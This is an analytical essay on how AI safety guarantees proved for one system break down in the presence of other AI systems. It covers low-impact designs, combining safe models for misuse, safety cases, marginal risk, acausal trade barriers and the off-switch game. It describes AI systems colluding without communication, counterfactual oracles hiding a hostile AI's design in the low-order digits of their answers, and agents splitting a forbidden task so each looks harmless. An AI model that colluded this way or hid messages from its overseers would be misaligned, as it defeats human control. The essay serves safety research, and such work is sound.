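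### Low impact, many times over

Low-impact designs let an AI system act freely as long as it changes the world very little. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the goal of maximising

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They cap u so that no amount of success can pay for a large impact.

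The penalty compares the world in which the system is switched on, X, with the world in which it never is, ¬X. To make ¬X a real possibility, the designers send the on-signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. In one version, they describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for a full set of values, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any V:

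R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Nobody has to list the possible harms, because a system that seized power would presumably disturb some of the measurements. Other AI systems don't seem to need listing either, since they exist in both worlds. Researchers are still far from a working version, and *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, finds problems even in defining low impact. But other AI systems would cause problems even with a perfect definition.

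A low-impact design measures an AI's impact against the ¬X world, in which the signal to switch the AI on fails. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal fails, people will probably try to switch the system on again. The ¬X world then also contains a working AI, and a large impact may look small by comparison. A rival's system can have the same effect. If the rival's system was going to crash a market anyway, a low-impact AI that crashes the market first has changed little by this measure.

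Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. In the simplest case, the effects add up. Suppose each system is allowed to raise the probability of a regional blackout by at most 0.1 percentage points above its level when that system was switched on. Three hundred such systems, switched on one after another, could raise it by 30 points without any of them breaking its limit. Safety degrades gradually in this case, because a system missing from the count adds at most another 0.1 points, provided that it has the same limit.

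Effects that depend on each other are worse, as Armstrong and Levinstein's own example shows. People want to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would not help, because saving the Earth is a large impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob, which each supply one of the two coordinates. Each evaluates its actions only in worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the correct coordinate changes almost nothing. But the laser hits the asteroid in the real world because both AIs are on.

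Armstrong and Levinstein propose this as a way to get useful work from low-impact systems. (It fails if Alice and Bob can observe each other, since each must then act on an assumption that it can see is false.) But the same structure could produce a harmful result. Each system has practically no impact without the other, so adding up their separate impacts doesn't show their combined impact.

Their suggested fix for harmful combinations is to make each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they describe as a patch rather than a general solution. Indifference may stop an AI from planning around the others, but it doesn't stop small effects from adding up, and in the laser example it makes the joint effect possible. The designer also has to specify what the AI should be indifferent to. Alice's goal refers to the event that switches Bob on, and the designer can't specify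 such an event for an unlisted system.

### Testing models one at a time

Developers of language models usually test new models for dangerous abilities before release. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a model can pass such a test and still contribute to misuse. At the time, the strongest models refused harmful requests, while weaker models with fewer safeguards often complied but did the work badly. The researchers divided harmful tasks between one model of each kind. They sent the strong model only requests that were harmless in themselves, so they didn't have to get around its safeguards.

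In one experiment, researchers gave AI models 300 programming tasks, each to write code with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models, never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded about 3% of the time at best, even when the researchers split the task into steps for it. Together, they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task hardly helped a single model, so the increase must have come from combining the two.

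The increase varied widely between pairs. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, two other open models, each succeeded about 25% of the time alone. With Claude 3 Opus, Mistral rose to 50% but Mixtral only to 31%, so a developer could not have predicted from their individual scores which pair to worry about. The tasks were synthetic and another AI model judged the results, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. All these models are long out of date, and the rates are now only of historical interest. More useful today is Jones and colleagues' recommendation to test combinations for as long as a model is in use, because a new release by anyone could create new risks.

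Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves with a small example that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In the example, anyone who has two particular harmless capabilities also gains a forbidden one. An agent with only one of the two is safe, but a pair of agents with one each is not. More generally, removing capabilities from a safe set leaves it safe, but merging two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. Spera also gives an exact test for groups. A group is unsafe if and only if its pooled capabilities contain a minimally unsafe set, meaning one that leads to something forbidden but would stop doing so if any one capability were removed.

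The test needs the capabilities of every member. If the listed agents have u<sub>1</sub> and an unlisted one has u<sub>2</sub>, the test wrongly classifies the group as safe, and the error is no smaller when only one agent is missing. Spera found that 42.6% of a sample of recorded tasks involving several tools contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how common such steps are, not how often they lead to harm.

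Two papers from 2026 study the problem in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* considers a policy against any skill that can both read files and send data over the network. A skill that only reads files passes, and so does one that only sends data, but an agent with both installed has the combination that the policy forbids. When agents running on nine different models were asked to use such combinations, the results ranged from carrying out the whole sequence to refusing almost every time.

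*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) gives a rough formula for how risk grows with the number of ways to combine skills. If there are N combinations and each leads to harm with average probability r, the chance of at least one harmful result is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. The formula treats the combinations as independent, which the paper presents as a simplification. If r is 0.0001 and only pairs are counted, 50 skills make 1,225 pairs and a risk of about 12%, while 200 skills make 19,900 pairs and a risk of about 86%. Leaving one skill off a list of 200 also leaves out the 199 pairs that include it.

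Applying the policy to everything installed on an agent together, rather than to each skill separately, solves the problem for that agent, because its owner can look up what is installed. It doesn't help if the second ability belongs to someone else's agent working on the same files.

### Subsystems in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer could write one in six steps. The developer first defines the "macrosystem", meaning all the AI systems and supporting infrastructure it wishes to deploy. It then specifies the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting. In the fourth step, it divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one agent and the classifier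 that monitors it. In the fifth, it assesses whether a subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and in the sixth, whether several could do so together.

The sixth step covers risks that tests of single models miss. Many systems might misbehave at the same moment, before the developer can respond, or pool their knowledge to do research that none could do alone. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how results improve as 10, 100 and then 1,000 systems work together, and monitoring the messages between them. They acknowledge that this is much harder than testing one subsystem. For example, training a thousand systems to attempt a coordinated takeover of a mock company would be difficult.

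The first step introduces the assumption that all subsystems are known. Because the macrosystem contains only what the developer wishes to deploy, it never includes someone else's agent. The fourth step therefore doesn't produce a subsystem for that agent, and the sixth doesn't cover how it might interact with the other subsystems. Outside agents can enter only in the third step, where the developer makes an assumption about them as part of the setting.

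Outside agents can also weaken the argument in the fifth step. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempting something catastrophic. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is

P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)].

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 49% chance of being caught, and the developer withdraws whatever it catches, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2%, however many there would otherwise be. But the developer may be unable to notice an outside agent's failed attempts to steal the model, or to withdraw that agent. A hundred unnoticed attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

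Deciding what to list is hard even for systems that a company uses knowingly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that no standard way exists to list an AI system's dependencies, which leaves blind spots where one supplier's product connects to another's. The paper mentions proposals for an AI "bill of materials", a list of components. This would help with parts that the operator installed, but not with agents that appear later.

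### Abilities that no member has

Many companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a group of agents could cross such a threshold while every member stays below it. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They think it might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that delegate work to each other.

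In their illustration, one agent coordinates the writing of a financial report. A second finds company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. If agents can find and hire each other, such a group can form without anyone planning it, and there may be no clear moment when it forms. It could also form suddenly, when someone adds a better coordinating agent to a network that already has the necessary skills.

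This is an argument about what might happen, not a measurement. Spera's proof shows that groups can have abilities their members lack, but it doesn't show that large networks will acquire dangerous ones. The results of Jones and colleagues are stronger evidence that models can do much more together than alone, but they cover only pairs of models, and a person designed how each pair worked together.

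Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for tasks that a network of agents solves routinely but no single member can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Anyone applying the first test needs to know which agents belong to the network and what each can do alone. The second test covers only traffic that someone is monitoring. Their larger plan would confine agents to controlled markets where each has a registered identity, so an agent would have to be listed before it could take part.

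### Answering only for one's own model

A developer might reply that it can't take responsibility for everything other companies release, only for the risk its own model adds, known as marginal risk. This idea has wide support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a new model offers more than existing tools do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download, because a model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheap and easy to get.

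To see whether this measure avoids the list, let R(S) be the total risk when the set of systems S is in use. Let i be the developer's model and N everything else. The model's added risk is

R(N and i) − R(N).

The risk a new system adds is the total risk with it minus the total risk without it. Other systems contribute to both totals, and their contributions cancel only if risks are additive. Suppose models A and B each create a 1% risk alone and a 40% risk together, with no risk if neither exists. If B is already available, releasing A raises the risk from 1% to 40%, an increase of 39 percentage points, but a developer who doesn't know about B will calculate an increase of only 1 point.

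Marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what others already pose, can miss the harm entirely when systems are substitutes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill without it, so the added risk from each is zero even though the worker is ill. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar calculation for companies racing to build superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

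When AI systems are substitutes, overlooking a rival's model is harmless, because it makes the developer's own contribution to risk look larger and encourages caution. The danger is a wrong entry, such as a rival's model listed as more capable or less protected than it is. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI could confirm this rigorously, overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and its own safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's.

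Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can confirm a rival's capabilities and safeguards. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and Anthropic had been unable to establish whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. Even with perfect information, the argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards holds only if using the two models together gives no extra help to someone planning harm. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, citing Jones and colleagues.

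The developer can also choose what to compare its model with. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the first kind, estimating the risk that would exist without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. This requires no list of rival models. But if the developer then adds only its own model to that baseline, it tests the model as if no other existed and will miss combinations like those Jones and colleagues found.

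If a developer measures a new model's added risk against a world that includes existing models, it needs a list of those models, and the baseline rises with every release. Twenty models that each add two percentage points of risk add 40 in total, though each looks acceptable compared with the one before. Chen and Alaga warn of this, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice "a slippery slope" for open-weight releases.

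The comparison is more reliable when the task is narrow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) considers an organisation that replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for public contracts with an AI system. The added risk is the risk from the new pair minus the risk from two human reviewers, and the organisation can observe both arrangements. Even so, an agent outside the organisation can change the result. If bidders start using AI agents that have learned which phrases the AI reviewer favours, the risk from the new pair rises, while the risk from two human reviewers may hardly change.

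Spera's framework implies that a developer can ignore other AI systems in one case, when its model supplies no capability that belongs to any minimally unsafe set. Any group that is unsafe with the model would then also be unsafe without it. To rely on this, the developer needs a complete list of minimally unsafe sets instead of a list of agents. However, reading files and sending data both belong to such a set, and an agent that can do neither has limited use.

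## Designs meant to stop AI systems from making deals with each other

Harmful combinations of AI systems can arise by accident or because a person sets them up. Sufficiently capable systems might also arrange one themselves, and some researchers worry they could do so without exchanging messages. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the counterfactual oracle design, has proposed two ways to prevent this. His 2015 proposal needs no list of other agents, as long as none of them can respond to whether the protected agent exists. His 2019 proposal is meant for oracles, for which that condition fails. It can work against one unknown rival but may fail against two.

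### Cooperation without communication

Armstrong's standard example has two agents, Clippy, which values only paperclips, and Stapley, which values only staples. They are in separate places and can't affect each other. Each can defect, which means making one item of the kind it values, or cooperate, which means making ten of the kind the other values. Clippy's results, in paperclips, are:

| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
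|---|---|---|
| Clippy cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy defects | 11 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Stapley does, Clippy gets one more paperclip by defecting, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) defects. But Armstrong assumes that the two agents reason identically and know it, so each knows the other will make the same choice. They get 10 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, so they cooperate.

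Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) illustrates it with the telepathic Betazoids of *Star Trek*. Ordinary game theory assumes that one player can change strategy while the other's stays fixed, but when a Betazoid switches to defection, the opponent switches too. Superrational agents don't need telepathy because, as *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) explains, the link between their choices is direct and doesn't depend on either one observing the other. Agents that simulate each other have a more ordinary reason to cooperate, which is that the opponent may be watching what they do.

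Hofstadter thought that knowing the other player thinks similarly was enough reason to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) calls that controversial, "to say the least", and proves a result for programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two groups of CliqueBots with slightly different code would always defect against each other. The paper's own programs look for proofs about their opponents. They can cooperate with programs written differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects against them.

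One such program, FairBot, cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this looks like a mistake to a causal reasoner. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither printout affects the other, so each could apparently gain by printing "defect". But if a program were going to print "defect", its opponent could not have found a correct proof that it would cooperate. This should worry an operator who relies on a list, because these programs can cooperate without any history with each other, as long as they have access to each other's code.

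Acausal trade extends the idea to agents that can't inspect each other. According to the LessWrong forum's entry on *Acausal Trade*, each may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Armstrong's introduction, *Acausal trade*, puts the agents in separate rooms and gives each only some probability of existing. Oesterheld considers cooperation with civilisations elsewhere in a multiverse.

Many people doubt that any of this would work. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that agents with no contact know nothing specific about each other, and that there are too many possible partners for even a superintelligence to model. Functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends such cooperation, is also disputed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper defending it, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong. The objection about missing knowledge is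 strong for partners in other universes but much weaker for two AI products on the same planet that learned from much the same data.

### A barrier that refers only to the agent's own activation

In *Acausal trade barriers*, his 2015 proposal, Armstrong changes Clippy's goal so that a deal is worth nothing to it. As in the low-impact designs, let X be the event that switches Clippy on, which has a tiny chance of failing. If p is the number of paperclips, Clippy's new goal is

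p′ = p − 𝔼(p | ¬X),

where the second term is the number of paperclips one would expect if Clippy had never been switched on.

If both agents cooperate, p is 10. If X had failed, Stapley would have had no way of knowing and would still have made ten paperclips, so 𝔼(p | ¬X) is also 10 and p′ = 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip, and without Clippy there would have been none, so p′ = 1 − 0 = 1. Armstrong changes Stapley's goal in the same way, and both agents now defect.

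The formula mentions no agent except Clippy. To see why it can still deal with the others, split p into the paperclips that Clippy makes, d, and those that everyone else makes, t. If t is the same whether or not Clippy is switched on, then

p′ = (d + t) − t = d.

It makes no difference whether t comes from one agent or a million, or whether the operator has heard of any of them. The operator doesn't need to modify Stapley either. Clippy gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting whatever Stapley does, so if Stapley predicts this, it gains nothing by cooperating.

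The designer doesn't have to know the payoffs, because the subtraction removes whatever the agent would gain from trade and leaves what it achieves directly. A reader of the post had complained that this was trivial, since anyone who writes the payoffs can make agents defect. Another reader asked whether the result was just a roundabout way of getting causal decision theory (CDT). The two are close, but an agent that starts with CDT may not keep it when it modifies itself, and the new goal could be combined with a more stable decision theory.

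So the barrier doesn't need a list, but it needs t to be independent of X, which is an assumption about what every other agent can find out. If Stapley can check whether Clippy exists, and makes paperclips only if Clippy exists, then 𝔼(p | ¬X) is 0 and cooperation is again worth 10. One agent that can check is enough to remove the barrier, and no one could detect such an agent from the formula.

The operator must also define X. Some readers thought this was easier than defining "the same agent", while others thought it was the same problem in another form. A suitable X might be the button failing to start the AI when someone presses it. As with low-impact AI, people would then probably press it again, so the subtraction would remove some of Clippy's own paperclips along with Stapley's, and Clippy would have less reason to make any.

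Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, argues that the barrier works between an agent and its copy in the next universe, since they will never interact, but fails if the copy is in the next room. In that case the two will meet after both have decided, and what happens at the meeting can depend on whether the agent exists and what it did. The barrier fails for AI systems that share an internet for the same reason, because they can interact after they decide.

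### A deal between two counterfactual oracles

Armstrong argued in 2019 that two counterfactual oracles are enough for a dangerous deal, even though each earns reward only when its answer is hidden and so seems to have nothing to trade. Each oracle would include in its message the design of a hostile AI that, once people built it, would secure the maximum reward for the other oracle.

Suppose each oracle's answer is hidden independently 1% of the time.

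| Hidden answers | Probability | Who is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0001 | Both oracles |
| Only oracle 1's | 0.0099 | Oracle 1 |
| Only oracle 2's | 0.0099 | Oracle 2 |
| Neither | 0.9801 | Neither oracle |

When oracle 1 is scored, people read oracle 2's message in 0.0099 / 0.01 = 99% of cases. The erasures that make each oracle indifferent to its readers also mean that oracle 2 gets no reward in those cases whatever it writes, so it can help oracle 1 without losing any reward. In return, oracle 1 helps oracle 2 in the cases where only oracle 2 is scored.

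The hostile AI only has to control the quantity that the oracle was asked about, and doesn't need to break into the scoring system. If oracle 1's hidden forecast of a company's profit was 10.00382, the AI can make the profit exactly 10.00382.

Including the design may make an oracle's own answer less accurate. Let m be the chance that the deal succeeds when people read the other oracle's message, which they do 99% of the time. The trade-off is then the same as for the two halves of a message, where r was the average score of an honest answer and s the score of a dangerous one that comes to nothing. The oracle gains from the deal if

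m > (r − s) / [0.99(1 − s)].

Armstrong notes that an oracle could put the design in the least significant part of its answer, where it would reduce accuracy very little. If r is 0.9 and s is 0.899, m only has to exceed about 0.01.

Even 1% may be too high, because somebody would have to extract the design, build the AI and let it act before the question resolves, and a short answer has little room for a design. The argument concerns systems much more capable than an oracle that forecasts profits, and it includes no experiment. But it refutes the idea that erasures alone remove every reason to manipulate readers. *a note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* uses oracles to argue more generally that such safety results remain correct within their models but "fall apart" once acausal trade is considered.

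Armstrong's own 2015 barrier doesn't help, because the hostile AI comes later and can probably see what both oracles did. The hostile AI rewards oracle 1 for taking part. If oracle 1 had never been switched on, there would be no oracle to reward, so the barrier subtracts nothing and the deal keeps its full value.

Having the oracles share one erasure event would help, since nobody would then read one oracle's message while the other was being scored. But m is the oracle's own estimate, and it includes the chance that a partner exists. Armstrong therefore warns that building only one oracle, or giving all oracles a single erasure event, isn't enough unless the oracle is sure this has been done. Even a complete and correct operator's list can fail to protect people if the oracle doesn't believe it. An oracle that wrongly suspects a partner could design an AI to search for other oracles and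 reward those that would have done the same. The oracle would gain nothing, but people would still read the design.

### Why causal decision theory is not enough

One remedy is to build oracles that use causal decision theory (CDT) and so never trade acausally. Armstrong considers a group of oracles safe if all of them are counterfactual oracles that use CDT. But an operator who controlled every oracle would have simpler solutions, such as the shared erasure. The problem is harder when a rival has an oracle with a different design or weaker security.

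Suppose oracle 1 uses CDT, oracle 2 uses FDT, and each knows the other's code. Oracle i can send an honest message, x<sub>i</sub>, or a dangerous one, y<sub>i</sub>. Oracle 2 commits to y<sub>2</sub>, and oracle 1 works this out from oracle 2's code. Reasoning purely causally, oracle 1 concludes that when its own answer is hidden, people will read y<sub>2</sub> 99% of the time and build an AI that makes y<sub>1</sub> the best-scoring answer. If that AI also makes the honest answer score 0, oracle 1 expects at least 0.99 from y<sub>1</sub> and at most 0.01 from x<sub>1</sub>. It therefore sends y<sub>1</sub>, and oracle 2 gets its side of the deal whenever it is the one being scored.

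The commitment doesn't have to come first, as long as oracle 2 would send y<sub>2</sub> regardless and oracle 1 can predict this. CDT prevents oracle 1 from proposing a deal, but also makes oracle 1 adapt to whatever it takes as given. Switching oracle 1 to FDT is no better, because both oracles would then be willing to trade.

### The anti-FDT agent

Armstrong's solution uses FDT to predict the other oracles and CDT to choose the answer. He calls the result an anti-FDT agent, or AFDT. The designer first picks a default output, a<sub>0</sub>, which can be a blank page. Oracle 1 then reasons in three steps.

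1. It assumes, as an FDT agent would, that its decision procedure outputs a<sub>0</sub> everywhere, including in copies of itself and in other agents' predictions of it.
2. It works out how the others would respond. A blank page will not bring oracle 2 any reward, so oracle 2 has no reason to send y<sub>2</sub> and sends x<sub>2</sub>.
3. It treats that response as fixed and picks its own best answer by causal reasoning. Against x<sub>2</sub>, the best answer is x<sub>1</sub>.

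The agent outputs r<sub>1</sub>(r<sub>2</sub>(a<sub>0</sub>)), where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> denote each oracle's best response to the other's message. The default output breaks the deal because oracle 2 has nothing to respond to. If oracle 1 instead started from the output FDT recommends, which is the deal, it would find that y<sub>1</sub> is the best response to y<sub>2</sub> and stay with the deal.

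This design gives the agent a false picture of the world, because the agent assumes it will give one output and then gives another. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and oracle 1 wins if the sides match. If oracle 1's default is heads, it expects a clever opponent to show tails, so it shows tails too. An opponent who follows this reasoning shows heads and wins. Armstrong accepts this loss in exchange for an agent that refuses all offers and makes others adjust.

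One reader questioned the second step. Oracle 1 assumes it will output a<sub>0</sub>, but oracle 2 may not know this, and the design needs oracle 2 to respond as if it did.

### One rival or two

Armstrong's list of arrangements that seem safe includes groups of counterfactual oracles in which all but one use AFDT, and groups that mix AFDT with CDT. He lists groups that mix FDT with CDT, or use only FDT, as potentially dangerous. An operator whose own oracles all use AFDT is therefore protected against one unlisted FDT oracle. The operator has to assume that no more than one exists, but doesn't need to know which it is or who built it.

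The three steps can fail when two FDT oracles, oracles 2 and 3, are unlisted and the AI they design rewards any oracle that joined in. In the second step, oracle 1 assumes that it outputs a blank page and works out what oracle 2 would do. Oracle 2 would still send y<sub>2</sub>, because it is trading with oracle 3. In the third step, oracle 1 takes y<sub>2</sub> as given and finds that its best answer is y<sub>1</sub>. By following its instructions correctly, oracle 1 joins a deal that it had no part in making.

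### Further limits of the anti-FDT agent

Armstrong names several more weaknesses. One is that a single rival can imitate the situation with two rivals by pretending that it would send y<sub>2</sub> whatever happened. Oracle 1 would then give in during the third step, as the CDT oracle did. To resist, Oracle 1 must recognise that the rival has no real interest in sending y<sub>2</sub> to an oracle that outputs a blank page.

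Sometimes the rival really can send only y<sub>2</sub>, perhaps because another agent built it that way to force this outcome. Oracle 1 then has to apply its reasoning to the maker's decision, because the rival makes none. The operator has to identify who built the rival and why, rather than identify the rival itself.

Low-bandwidth oracles, which choose from a short list of vetted answers, can collude under any decision theory if one answers first and the next can see that answer. The first can openly start a dangerous sequence for the second to finish. Even CDT oracles can do this, because the first answer causally affects the second. Counterfactual oracles avoid this problem because the resulting AI would exist only in worlds where people read the messages, and each oracle is indifferent to the worlds where people read its own message. If low-bandwidth oracles answer simultaneously and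 in isolation, Armstrong judges CDT and AFDT safe and FDT dangerous.

The agent must also know which oracle it is. If it thinks it might be any of several copies, it could reasonably ask which policy would be best for all of them, which would bring even a CDT agent back to something like FDT. Armstrong suggests telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that if it isn't, it should behave as if it were.

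Finally, AFDT is a poor way to make decisions in general. It defects in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, whatever the default output is. An AFDT agent would therefore try to design a successor that doesn't use AFDT, so the operator has to make sure that neither training nor the system's own optimisation removes it. Nobody knows how to train a system to use AFDT either. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that ignores both the causal and the acausal effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but it is unlikely to emerge by default, and no known training method makes it more likely.

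### Deleting the answers of every similar process

A reader of Armstrong's argument described a failure that involves no deal. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields. Each simulates a world in which it doesn't exist and reports what happens there. Suppose both sets of figures happen to encode the same hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, the share-price figures lead people to build that AI, which then takes control of farming and makes the crop yields encode its source code. The crop oracle has therefore correctly predicted what would happen without it. The share-price oracle's prediction is correct for the same reason, with the roles of crops and shares reversed. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't prevent this failure, because neither oracle has negotiated or tried to influence anything.

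The same reader suggested a logical counterfactual, which is a supposition about a computation's output rather than about what one machine does. Each oracle would search its simulated world for every process that shares its logical structure and delete that process's output. The reader compared this to a simulation that returns 7 whenever anything in it tries to compute the millionth digit of pi. Mathematics books in that world would also give the digit as 7. Similarly, an oracle would predict a world in which no system like it had ever given an answer, and every oracle could behave as if it were the only one.

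This would replace the list with a search, which could find oracles the operator had never heard of. Another commenter objected that whoever poses the question must still model the other oracle in the first place. If a simulation leaves out a rival's private system, the search can't find and delete it. The proposal also depends on what counts as the same structure. Its author suspected that one oracle of each type would still be dangerous, since two different designs might not recognise each other.

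Cooperation between near-copies is also hard to predict. In *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, Hobson imagines a machine that copies a person but deletes a random 0.001% of the neurons. The original wants to know how likely the copy is to cooperate if the original does. The two choices have no causal connection, and Hobson asks how anyone would calculate the probability, "even in principle". Two language models from different companies differ far more than the person and the copy do. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the same problem, because it too relies on logical counterfactuals that nobody has fully worked out how to construct.

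### Simulators that no list could include

One objection to Armstrong's instruction to behave as "the oracle in this box" implies that the list must include AI systems beyond Earth. Developers might train the oracle by ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to give the right answers to examples. A distant superintelligence could in principle be simulating the oracle's whole environment, including its training data and the question it is now answering. The oracle has no way to distinguish the simulated box from the real one. If it accounts for the possibility that it is in the simulation, the answer that scores best may be whatever the simulator rewards.

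One reply was to give such worlds a prior probability of zero, so that no evidence could make the oracle believe in them. This would work against most simulators, though perhaps not against one able to simulate the entire reachable universe. The objector answered that a designer can set a prior only when building the system. If a developer trains a general model and later adds an instruction to the question telling it to rule out such worlds, the instruction does not help, because the simulator can include the same instruction in its simulation and reward the oracle for ignoring it.

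There is no evidence that such simulators exist, and the argument works only if the oracle takes them seriously enough to change its answer. The sceptics' point about numbers also applies here, since countless possible simulators would want different things and their influences might largely cancel. A model trained to predict profits also has little reason to think about them. But an operator can't answer the objection by improving the inventory, because the simulators may lie outside the observable universe. The operator would have to limit what the oracle considers or what its answers can do.

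### How the damage grows

In the profit example from the discussion of forecasting, an unlisted oracle with a tenth of the influence on readers moved the listed oracle's answer from 10 to about 10.5, and one with less influence moved it less. The harm from a deal instead appears abruptly. The oracle answers honestly when m is below its threshold, so the unlisted partner does no harm, but just above the threshold the oracle sends the design for a hostile AI. The partner doesn't need a large audience either, because one reader who builds the AI is enough.

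Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal the change. An answer of 10.00382 where the honest forecast was 10 is off by less than 0.04%, but its later digits might be part of the design. A small difference also decides whether the barrier works when Clippy can trade with an agent that can check on it. If that agent can offer 0.9 paperclips for Clippy's cooperation, Clippy prefers the one paperclip it can make itself, but if the agent can offer 1.1, the barrier is useless.

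The operator can reduce m without knowing who the partner might be, by limiting how much information each answer can carry. If the oracle may report profits only as whole numbers from 0 to 25, each answer carries less than five bits, though a thousand such answers can still carry about 4,700 bits.

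## Shutdown guarantees proved for one human and one machine

An operator who can't rule out a harmful plan in advance will at least want to be able to switch the machine off. That may not be easy, because a capable machine has a reason to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want. Their theorem covers one human and one machine. If a second machine is present, the first may still have a reason to leave its switch alone, but the harm may happen anyway.

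### The off-switch game

In the game, the machine's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences. It can take one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine moves first. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell the human its plan and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

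A rational human says "go" unless U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a human, waiting is at least as good for the machine as either alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

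The result holds only if the machine is uncertain about U and the human has good judgement. A machine that is certain of U learns nothing by asking, and it will bypass a human who might wrongly stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. If the switch worked at random, the machine would never gain by waiting, because a shutdown would carry no information about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which also models one human and one machine, finds that the machine never bypasses a fully rational human and defers to a less rational one only if it is uncertain.

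### Adding a third system

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, at the extreme, their two players could represent the human race and all AI systems together. The list would then include every system, but all of them would have to act as one agent with one goal. An operator normally has one machine among many. The paper leaves a second human to future work and doesn't model a second machine, but its formula for the gain from waiting works with any rule for when the "go" arrives, including one in which a third system sends it.

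Suppose an AI assistant with access to the human's account answers in a fraction t of cases, and always says "go". Waiting is worth 6 when the human answers and 2 when the assistant does, so on average it is worth

6(1 − t) + 2t = 6 − 4t.

This is above 2 for every t below 1, so the machine still has a reason to wait. But the probability of the harmful action rises from 0 to 0.4t.

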